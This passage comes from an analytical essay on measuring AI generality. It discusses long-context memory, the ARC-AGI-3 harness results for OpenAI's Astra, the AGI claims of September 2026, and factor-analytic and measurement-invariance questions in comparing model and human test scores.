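The new session matters because a long context window might otherwise be enough to pass. If someone talked to a system without a break at 150 words a minute, 48 hours would produce 432,000 words, or roughly 580,000 tokens. OpenAI tests models on texts of that length by hiding eight similar items in them and asking for a particular one. On texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. Astra might therefore recall two days of talk by keeping all of it in its context window. A week of talk would take about two million tokens, which is beyond the longest range in OpenAI's results.

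Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of substitution a "capability contortion", in which developers use a system's strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another, making the system seem more general than it is. They discuss two cases.

In the first, a long context window takes the place of storage. A programmer might load an entire codebase into the context for the model to work on. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, so a system that rereads a million-token history before every reply costs $10 per reply, or $1,000 for a hundred replies. OpenAI has separate rates for cached text, but the customer still pays for the whole history each time.

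In the second case, document search takes the place of accurate recall. The software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, so the model makes fewer things up. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing record of its own experience. They accept that search can also cover private documents, but consider looking up facts in a database a poor substitute for learning from experience.

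They worry about contortions mainly because these can mislead forecasts. Someone who sees a system answer questions about last week's meeting may conclude that it can learn on the job, and expect AGI too soon. Khoja and Hiscott add that long contexts are impractical over weeks or months, and suggest that lasting changes to a model's weights may be necessary.

Better long-context scores weaken this argument's objection about overloaded attention, at least for finding items in a text. Developers also no longer have to choose between keeping everything in the context window and losing it. When the window fills up, systems usually use compaction, in which the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. Each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier attempt to fix a bug failed. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the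 next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature for long sessions. Its announcement doesn't show that the notes would help in a new session a week later, which is what the storage tasks require.

### The ARC-AGI-3 result

A dispute over another test shows how much saved state can change a score. The ARC Prize Foundation made ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games on coloured grids. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. A system scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. The foundation keeps its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, plain so that all models play under the same conditions.

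In July 2026, OpenAI complained that this harness made its models look worse than they were. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only the past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest moves too. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports results from keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

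The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning state. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms both figures, which come from the foundation's own tests on unpublished games. Each figure is the best score with that harness, but the two were obtained at different levels of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare scores within each row of this table.

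| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort when its state was kept, but its score varied between 17.5% and 62.7% when it was not. Keeping the state also cut the cost of the run at maximum effort from $26,100 to about $17,300, presumably because the model did not have to work out each game again after every move.

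Critics concluded that the harness had produced the high score, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But the second harness contains no solutions and only preserves what the model has already worked out, so it cannot make up for a model's failure to understand the game. The comparison with people also supports using this harness, since human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games under those conditions too.

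ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could write and run programs. For one maze game with guards, Astra built separate tools for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats the results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

The ARC-AGI-3 result matters less for the AGI Score than the publicity suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues connect these games with adaptation, a reasoning task worth one point, but they score that task by card sorting. The games do not test storage, because the saved state only has to last until the game ends, and nobody asked Astra about a game in a new session two days later.

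### Whether memory outside the model counts

The argument for counting saved state and memory files is that people use a whole system, not just a set of weights. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use. Bauschard (2026) adds in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that people rely on notebooks, calculators and other people, so it is not obvious why an AI system should have to give up its tools to qualify.

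The rules for the storage tasks only partly answer this. They require testers to disable external tools, such as internet search, but do not mention a notes file that belongs to the product. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience. If an added module is acceptable, a notes file cannot be ruled out simply because it is an addition.

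A notes file would raise the score considerably, because six of the ten storage points are for things a system can easily write down: user preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short texts and lists. The other four points, for faces and voices, films, and visual designs, would be harder to earn with written notes, since a description of a face rarely identifies one person among several. The preference task also requires the system to apply a rule without a reminder, so it has to find the right note unprompted.

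A psychologist testing memory would give no credit to someone who looked up a phone number in a diary. This supports excluding files from a test of the model's own storage. But a buyer who wants an assistant that remembers instructions has little reason to care where it keeps them. It makes sense to run the storage tasks twice, once with the product's memory and once without, and publish both results. ARC Prize now does this with its two harnesses. If the scores with memory held up after a month as well as after two days, the claim that such methods fail over long periods would be much weaker.

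### The AGI claims of September 2026

The CHC-based definition was part of this debate before Astra's release. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd used the definition's ten abilities and GPT-5's score of 57% to discuss how far models still were from people. However, the people who announced AGI in September 2026 did not rely on the definition.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era", and he said elsewhere that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. It compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to robots that make coffee. The comparison's introduction mentions psychometric tests in general but not the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Even Gary Marcus,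 who co-wrote that definition, answered Huang with a different standard, a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. Under that standard, a system that completed eight of the tasks would provide strong evidence of generality.

Others who accepted that AGI had arrived used weaker standards than the battery. The consultancy Forrester had defined its first stage of AGI as being effective in a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges that Astra meets this standard, but concedes that current models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months. Hendrycks and colleagues would count that failure against a system under storage. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality and skill as separate,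 so a system can be general and still do many things badly. The CHC-based definition requires both, which is why GPT-4 scored only 27% on it.

Some of the sceptics' objections would stand even if a system had a perfect AGI Score. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. The battery measures what a system can do, but not how much data it needed to learn it. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, finds that Astra does his work faster but lacks a creative spark. The battery includes listing uses for a pencil, but nothing like inventing a new theory. ARC Prize, whose test produced the most impressive number, does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that its games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

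Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales raised the objection closest to the CHC-based definition. He said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he expected it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Graders could test his prediction with the storage tasks, for example by showing Astra several new faces with their names and asking for the names two days later in a new session.

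## Testing whether AI systems show the same factors as people

Sorting AI benchmarks by CHC's broad abilities assumes that two reasoning tests, for example, measure a single ability in models, as they do in people. Since 2023, researchers have tested this assumption with factor analyses of AI models' scores. Nearly all of these analyses find a strong general factor, and none has yet recovered the CHC broad abilities. But most of the data have flaws that could make a general factor look stronger than it is and hide any broad abilities the models have.

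### How the test works

The researcher starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark, so that models take the place of people and benchmarks the place of tests. The researcher then correlates every pair of benchmarks, extracts factors and decides how many to keep, often by parallel analysis. This involves shuffling the scores within each column, which destroys any real correlation, and repeating the process thousands of times. The researcher keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the factors of the same rank in the shuffled tables. Finally, the researcher checks which benchmarks load on each factor and compares the result with the pattern found in people.

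CHC theory predicts that benchmarks of the same broad ability will correlate more highly with one another than with benchmarks of other abilities, and that the same groups will appear in different samples of models. If benchmarks group by something else, such as difficulty, or if the groups change with the models, then the CHC labels describe what the tests contain but not how models differ.

A general factor alone is weak support for using CHC. Many rival theories also predict one, and Horn's version of the theory has no general factor. A very strong general factor would even be a reason not to report separate broad scores, because each would add little information beyond the total score.

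### The first analyses

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of text-based tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The analysis kept three factors, which together account for 82% of the variance: comprehension (33%), language modelling, which means predicting the next piece of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

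The reasoning factor is the closest of the three to fluid reasoning. Two pattern-matching tasks designed to measure fluid reasoning loaded on it at 0.74 and 0.88. But a test of social bias loaded at 1.01 and a test of recognising toxic comments at 0.83, while two tests of deduction loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28, even though CHC theory puts deduction under fluid reasoning together with induction. CHC theory also has no counterpart to next-word prediction.

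Some evidence suggests that these factors are distinct. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50). But the three-factor model fits the data poorly. Its comparative fit index, which measures the improvement over a model with no correlations, is 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The sample of 29 models is also very small for estimating 351 correlations. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.56 would run from 0.24 to 0.77. A second, Bayesian analysis sorted the tasks into much the same groups, but it used the same models.

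*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) tested CHC theory more directly. It used 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 12 tests, three for each of four broad abilities. The tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The planned statistical model, which placed the four abilities under a general factor, failed because the software could fit it only by giving two of the abilities a negative variance, which is impossible.

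This table gives correlations that Ilić and Gignac report. If their labels worked as CHC theory predicts, the first correlation in each row would be clearly higher than the second.

| Broad ability | Average correlation among its own three tests | Average correlation with the three tests of domain-specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Quantitative knowledge | 0.67 | 0.70 |
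| Reading and writing | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Several of the mathematics tests have only 29 to 53 questions, and the resulting measurement error lowers all their correlations. Correcting for this error closes the small gap for quantitative knowledge (0.80 against 0.79), but the gap for fluid reasoning is still large (0.61 against 0.81).

That failure may be due more to the choice of tests than to the theory. In HellaSwag, one of the three fluid reasoning tests, the AI system picks the sentence that best continues an everyday scene. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on a reading test, but only at 0.45 and 0.58 with scores on the other two fluid reasoning tests, which were both mathematical. Ilić and Gignac also took questions for both fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge from the same elementary mathematics exam. They accept that none of their tests is a good measure of fluid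 reasoning.

Ilić and Gignac then found a model that did fit, with a general factor that accounts for 66% of the variance and a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. Because they chose this model after looking at the data, its good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a model specified in advance. Knowledge and reading are also closely related in people, with a correlation of 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren that Ilić and Gignac cite.

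Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Gignac and another colleague had argued earlier that language models show achievement, meaning expertise gained through training, rather than intelligence, because a test of intelligence requires tasks that are new to the test-taker. Krakauer says the 2024 study concluded that models show achievement, but Ilić and Gignac leave the question open. Their data cannot show which it is, because test scores would correlate positively whether some models had more training on everything or better general reasoning.

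Other researchers found one large component in different data. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families. Their first component is close to an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for about 80% of the variance, according to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The next two components mainly reflect mathematics and programming. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports a first component that accounts for 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish.

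### The 2026 analyses

Haznitrama and colleagues, who developed the NeuroCognition tests, also analysed scores collected by Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they kept one factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

Krakauer found an even larger component, with fewer models. He had complete data for 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional knowledge), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance. By the formula in the first section, this is the share that five tests produce when they all correlate at 0.875:

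(1 + 4 × 0.875) / 5 = 4.5 / 5 = 90%

If five tests had the correlations usual in people, 0.45 to 0.50, the first component would explain 56 to 60% of the variance. This share also depends on which benchmarks are in the set. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only nine models had complete data and the first component's share fell to 62%. Scores on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

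He also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, without GPQA Diamond.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as a rise and fall, which he attributes to companies first following the same recipe of larger models and more data, then beginning to specialise in reasoning, code and tool use. The first and last rows can't support this interpretation because they include too few models. Scores from four models can form at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. With three models, it must account for at least half. Krakauer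 acknowledges that four models are too few to test for a second factor. In every set he could test, parallel analysis kept one factor and rejected the second.

The drop from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but still only eight and seven. With so few models, a difference between correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 for any one pair of benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

### Models from the same family

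Psychologists try to test people who are unrelated to one another, but AI models are often related. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, called a base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. They also release the same design in several sizes. In the 2023 HELM study, 21 of the 29 models came from OpenAI, Cohere or AI21.

Related models make a sample look much larger than it is. Suppose a leaderboard has 500 models, 50 near-copies of each of ten base models, and two benchmarks correlate at 0.6. Treating the 500 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.65. With ten independent models, the interval is −0.05 to 0.89, so the data would be only weak evidence that the benchmarks are related. A few strong base models can also create a general factor, because all their copies will do well on every benchmark.

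Ilić and Gignac tried to exclude related models by removing 85% of the 3,862 on the leaderboard, which left 591. They dropped models with nearly identical scores, and then models of the same size with similar names. The results hardly changed between their strict and looser selections, which suggests that exact copies did not distort them much. However, these filters can miss related models, because two developers can fine-tune the same base model and give the results quite different names. The median model in the final sample had 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about the size of the widely shared Mistral 7B, so many of the 591 may have had the same origin.

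A stricter check keeps only one model per family, but this leaves few models. Another option is to compare only models fine-tuned from the same base. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, did this using the leaderboard's scores for more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. They assumed that a few hidden capabilities determine the benchmark scores in the same way for every base, while the influence of one capability on another may differ between bases. They looked for the capabilities that best fitted the scores of models fine-tuned from four bases, two from Meta's Llama series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series.

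The result was a chain in which general problem-solving contributes to instruction following, which in turn contributes to advanced mathematics. To test the second link, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems rose. This experiment is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. The rise in scores also suggests that some apparent gains in mathematics come from following the question's instructions more closely.

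The first link is less certain. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The chain also doesn't resemble the CHC list, which has no broad ability for following instructions. The result also depends on the benchmarks, since one of the six was designed to measure instruction following.

A later statistical model of the leaderboard depends even more on such choices. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense, and logical and linguistic reasoning. The order in which the researchers listed the benchmarks determines what each skill represents, so the labels are not independent evidence that AI models have these abilities.

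### Later and larger models

Factor analyses of AI models often combine systems released years apart, and the later ones are better at nearly everything. This can inflate the general factor. The same would happen if psychologists tested four-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds as one group, because the older children would do better on everything. Psychologists prevent this by using separate norms for each age.

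Improvement in models over time can create a general factor by itself. Suppose that release date accounts for 60% of the variance in each of five benchmarks, and that the rest of each score is unrelated to the others. Every pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.6, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 68% of the variance, even though the scores are uncorrelated among models released on the same date.

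In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. He removed this trend by predicting every score from the release date and analysing only the differences from the prediction. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The trend inflates the general factor but does not explain all of it. A model that does better on one of these benchmarks than others released around the same time usually does better on the rest too.

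Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and in how much data and computing power they were trained with. Larger models did better on all three factors in the 2023 HELM study, most clearly on comprehension, which correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, and the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters.

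Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for scale, and warns against applying CHC theory to AI testing for this reason. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the leaderboard on 19 sets of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts.

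Model size explains part of the general factor, but the remaining correlation is about as high as in people. Some of it may still reflect scale, because the number of parameters does not measure how much training data a developer used. Near-copies of models are also a problem, because Kearns excluded models only for missing results.

Kearns's other main argument is weaker than it looks. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests share. In Kearns's preferred model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Unlike the ordinary model, that model includes model size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. But Kearns also fitted a model with the curve and without size, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor broke up because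 of the curve rather than the control for size. The new factors also all rise with model size, so there could still be a general factor above them.

A better check would remove the effects of release date and training compute together. Krakauer removed only the effect of date, and Kearns only the effect of size. Jin and colleagues came closest by comparing models with the same base, which share the same size and initial training.

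### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum. The differences between their scores are then small, and chance accounts for a larger share of them. Suppose that models' true scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points and that chance adds error with a standard deviation of 5. The reliability is 225/(225 + 25) = 0.9. If the true scores later bunch near the top, with a standard deviation of 5, the reliability falls to 0.5. Correlations with other benchmarks also fall, even if the models are no more specialised than before.

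This could explain part of the decline that Krakauer attributes to specialisation. On his five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% for those from April to September 2024, while the average score rose from 59% to 80%. One way to check is to see whether the decline remains without the questions that nearly every model answers correctly.

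Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities has a different problem. He removed the first component from the scores and correlated the remainders. Because seven of the ten correlations were negative, he concluded that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on at least one other. If the remainders vary equally across the five benchmarks, subtracting the average makes their mean correlation exactly −1/4, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24.

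The pattern among these correlations is more informative than their average. MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. Under CHC theory, a tester would expect the two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, to pair with each other, but they didn't. Difficulty is a simpler explanation for the split, since the competition mathematics in MATH and the graduate science in GPQA Diamond are hard for most models, while the school word problems in GSM8K are much easier. As models improve, they start gaining on easy tests before hard ones, so tests of similar difficulty can form a factor even if they require different abilities.

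Kearns's three largest factors show a similar sequence. The first includes counting objects and starts to rise in small models. The second includes sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third includes tracking shuffled objects and appears mainly in the largest models. To test whether the factors reflect ability or difficulty, a researcher could use an easy and a hard test of each ability. If the easy tests group together across abilities, the factors reflect difficulty.

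### Abilities that the benchmarks leave out

The leaderboard Ilić and Gignac used had no tests of visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed. The other analyses also relied mainly on text. A battery of reading, knowledge, mathematics and programming tests could provide evidence for at most a few of CHC's broad abilities, and it will tend to exaggerate the general factor. The same happens with people, whose scores on the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, higher than the usual average for a varied battery.

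Haznitrama and colleagues found a hint that a wider battery would give different results. Across ten models, the total NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks, but scores on the image version of the matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. If that result held up, visual reasoning would be largely separate from the general factor in models, whereas in people matrices are among the best measures of g. But even with all ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.09 correlation would run from about −0.57 to 0.68, which includes a fairly strong relationship.

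A proper study of whether AI systems show the CHC structure would need at least three tests for each broad ability, including memory and the processing of images and sound, and many models from separate families. People should also take the same adapted tests, to confirm that their scores still group into the CHC factors. Otherwise, a failure to find those factors in models could simply mean that adapting the tests changed what they measure, as happened with the digit-span test that became a reading task.

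Even this study would miss abilities that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term storage on the AGI definition. If every model in a sample scored zero, no storage factor would appear, just as none appears in people for an ability everyone has equally. A tester would still need to measure storage separately to find that the models all lack an ability people have.

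## Deciding whether a score means the same for a machine as for a person

Suppose a model and a 25-year-old each solve 28 of 35 matrices puzzles. A psychologist can use the person's score to draw conclusions about their other reasoning abilities, because decades of data link matrices scores to other kinds of reasoning. The model's score supports the same conclusions only if the test has construct validity and measurement invariance, and evidence from people alone cannot establish either for models.

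### Construct validity and measurement invariance

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Nobody can observe such an attribute directly, so researchers have to support a test's validity with many predictions, each of which could have failed.

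Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with another anxiety scale support the anxiety interpretation. Negligible correlations with social class and career aims count against ambition.

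Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of validity in 2004, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone do not meet this standard because they do not establish causes. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in *Position*, which calls for an end to testing AI with human tests.

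Careful test construction doesn't show that a score means the same for a machine as for a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the CHC-based definition of AGI its highest mark for having a repeatable procedure, but explains that standardization establishes only repeatability. It doesn't show that the adapted items measure the same property in a machine as in a person, or that a score means the same for models with different architectures. It also doesn't make the conditions of memory, tools and prompting comparable.

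Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues use William Meredith's 1993 definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the ability, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The two groups' average scores can still differ, but only because their abilities differ.

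Researchers often check a simpler, linear version for each item:

score = intercept + (loading × ability) + error

The loading is how steeply the score rises with ability, and the intercept is the average score at the zero point of the ability scale. If only the loadings match for models and people, the test has metric invariance, a weaker form of measurement invariance. Comparing averages fairly also requires equal intercepts. A digit-span test that keeps the digits in view only for models doesn't have equal intercepts, because models score higher than people with the same working memory, whatever that level is.

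*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing invariance under each new set of conditions, since evidence from one set does not automatically apply to another.

### Equal totals from different items

A test can fail this condition even when people and models have the same total score. In an invented example, a researcher gives a ten-item test and compares only the people and models who got exactly 6 right.

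| | People with a total of 6 | Models with a total of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the easy item | 90% | 40% |
| Pass the hard item | 30% | 85% |
| Average correct on the other eight items | 4.8 | 4.75 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

If the test were invariant and the total fairly indicated ability, both groups would pass each item at about the same rate. Instead, their pass rates differ by 50 and 55 percentage points in opposite directions, so the gaps nearly cancel in the total. The labels "easy" and "hard" are also accurate only for people.

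The tie depends on the mix of items. Suppose the researcher gives the same test-takers new ten-item tests made up only of items like these two. The test-takers' average scores would be as follows.

| New test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 easy items, 2 hard | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| 5 easy items, 5 hard | 6.0 | 6.25 |
| 2 easy items, 8 hard | 4.2 | 7.6 |

People score almost three points higher on the first test and more than three points lower on the last. None of the three mixes is the correct one, so the question of which group has more ability has no answer on this scale.

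Item response theory gives the same result. With a = 1, the log-odds of passing an item are ability minus difficulty, θ − b. Subtracting one item's log-odds from the other's removes θ and leaves only the difference in difficulty. The easy item is about 3.0 units easier than the hard one for people, but about 2.1 units harder for models. No value of θ can turn one pattern into the other, so no single ability estimate on the human scale describes these models.

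Matching pass rates would not prove that a score means the same thing, though, because a model could have memorised exactly those items that people find easy. A fair comparison requires invariance, but construct validity needs separate evidence.

### Differences between people and processes inside one mind

Even in people, the factors in CHC theory may not correspond to anything at work inside an individual, because they are derived from differences between people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made this argument about factor models in general in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). Their opening example is the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without extraordinary intelligence. This claim treats intelligence as a cause inside Einstein, which an analysis of many people's scores cannot establish.

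Their example is an imaginary test-taker called John, whose level of intelligence gives him a 70% chance of solving a certain item. This could mean that John would succeed on 70% of attempts, or that 70% of people at his level always solve the item and the other 30% never do. The two possibilities produce identical data when everyone takes the test once. To tell them apart, a psychologist would have to test John many times and erase his memory of the item after each attempt.

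Weinberger argues that a factor that causes anything must do so within individuals, not only between people. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, a response to Weinberger, Borsboom credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind factor models. If Weinberger is right, calling a factor a cause requires evidence about its effects within individuals, which the usual test data do not provide.

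The objection is convincing against treating the broad abilities as parts that a mind must have, but much weaker against using them to choose which tasks to include. Whether a system can remember a new name for two days does not depend on what causes the differences between people.

A tester can give a language model the same item a hundred times in fresh sessions, with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. One model might solve each item in 70% of its sessions, while another might solve the same 70% of items every time and never solve the rest. Both would have the same average score, but the first is unreliable and the second has specific gaps.

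### Other ways to reach the right answer

A task that isolates one ability in people may not isolate it in a machine. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes an early form of this problem. A developer can look at the tasks in a human intelligence test, work out the abstract solution and write it into a program, as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY. The program gets the right answers, but the developer did the reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

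Training a system can have a similar effect to writing the solution by hand. Chen notes that researchers have already built systems specifically to solve IQ puzzles, and that a developer can train for each subtest separately. For such a system, unlike for a person, a high matrices score is weak evidence of ability on other reasoning tasks.

General-purpose models can also be sensitive to things that should not matter. Sühr and colleagues cite work by McCoy and others in which language models did better when the correct answer was a common string of text. If two reasoning problems have the same structure but one has a more common answer, a difference in the model's success partly measures how common the answers are.

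This objection means testers can't assume that the model used the human ability, but it doesn't prove that the model used something else. Testers can investigate case by case by checking whether a model also solves unfamiliar kinds of reasoning problems. If it does, it is hard to explain as a specialised solver.

### Human limits that models do not share

Many human tests are informative only because people have limits. Reddy lists several limits that CHC-based tests assume, including a working memory of about seven items and gradual forgetting. He concludes that comparing models with people is a category error, like using a recall test to measure a database's memory. His data have serious scoring faults, but this argument doesn't depend on the data.

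Reddy is right about tests that measure the limit itself, such as digit span. But his database example weakens his argument, because a recall test would show whether the database returns the right record, which its owner needs to know. Models also have limits. Reddy credits them with perfect recall within their context, but even GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than any he tested, often missed the right item in OpenAI's long-text tests.

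The argument therefore supports dropping or redesigning some tests, mainly those of memory span and speed. It applies less to tests of vocabulary or arithmetic, where the difficulty lies mostly in what the test-taker has to know and work out.

### Whether to replace human tests with tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues make the most developed case against using human tests on AI models. They compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot was dead. Reading a model's score as if it were a person's involves two mismatches. The first is in the population, because psychologists calibrated the items on people, and the factor loadings may be different in models. The second is in the construct, because human traits summarise patterns in the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives,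 and the patterns worth measuring in models may be different.

Their own data are about personality. They gave GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire 100 times and analysed its answers as if they came from 100 people. One item asks how far respondents agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. They had to leave out 18 other items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

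This is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence about models in general. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person retaking a questionnaire than like a hundred different people, so there is little reason to expect the runs to differ in open-mindedness. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is disputable, but they chose it because nobody has established what a representative sample of models would be. The result also doesn't show whether an ability test would fail in the same way.

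Another of their arguments applies better to personality than to ability. On a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, human averages are close to the middle. If half the items are worded in reverse, a model that always gives the same answer also scores in the middle, so it can get a "human-like" average without any human-like trait. On a test with right and wrong answers, always giving the same answer earns only a chance score, so a high score must have another explanation.

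Tests made for AI would also face the problem of invariance, because it arises between models too. Sühr and colleagues use the example of MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a model improves by 10 percentage points in law and falls by 50 in chemistry, it gains about 176 correct answers and loses about 152. Its total score rises, though few people would say that it had become more intelligent.

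New tests also need to be validated. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines an instrument made for language models, in which one model rates another on nine cognitive dimensions. The study's premise is that a well-motivated construct doesn't automatically produce a working test. Chen points out a drawback of replacing human tests. If people and AI systems took different IQ tests, "IQ" would have two meanings, and the scores couldn't be used to compare them.

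There is a strong case against inferring a human trait from a model's score without further evidence, but it is a weaker reason to stop using the test items. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that comparing models with people on human tests can give valuable insight into what models can do.

### Claims that need less evidence

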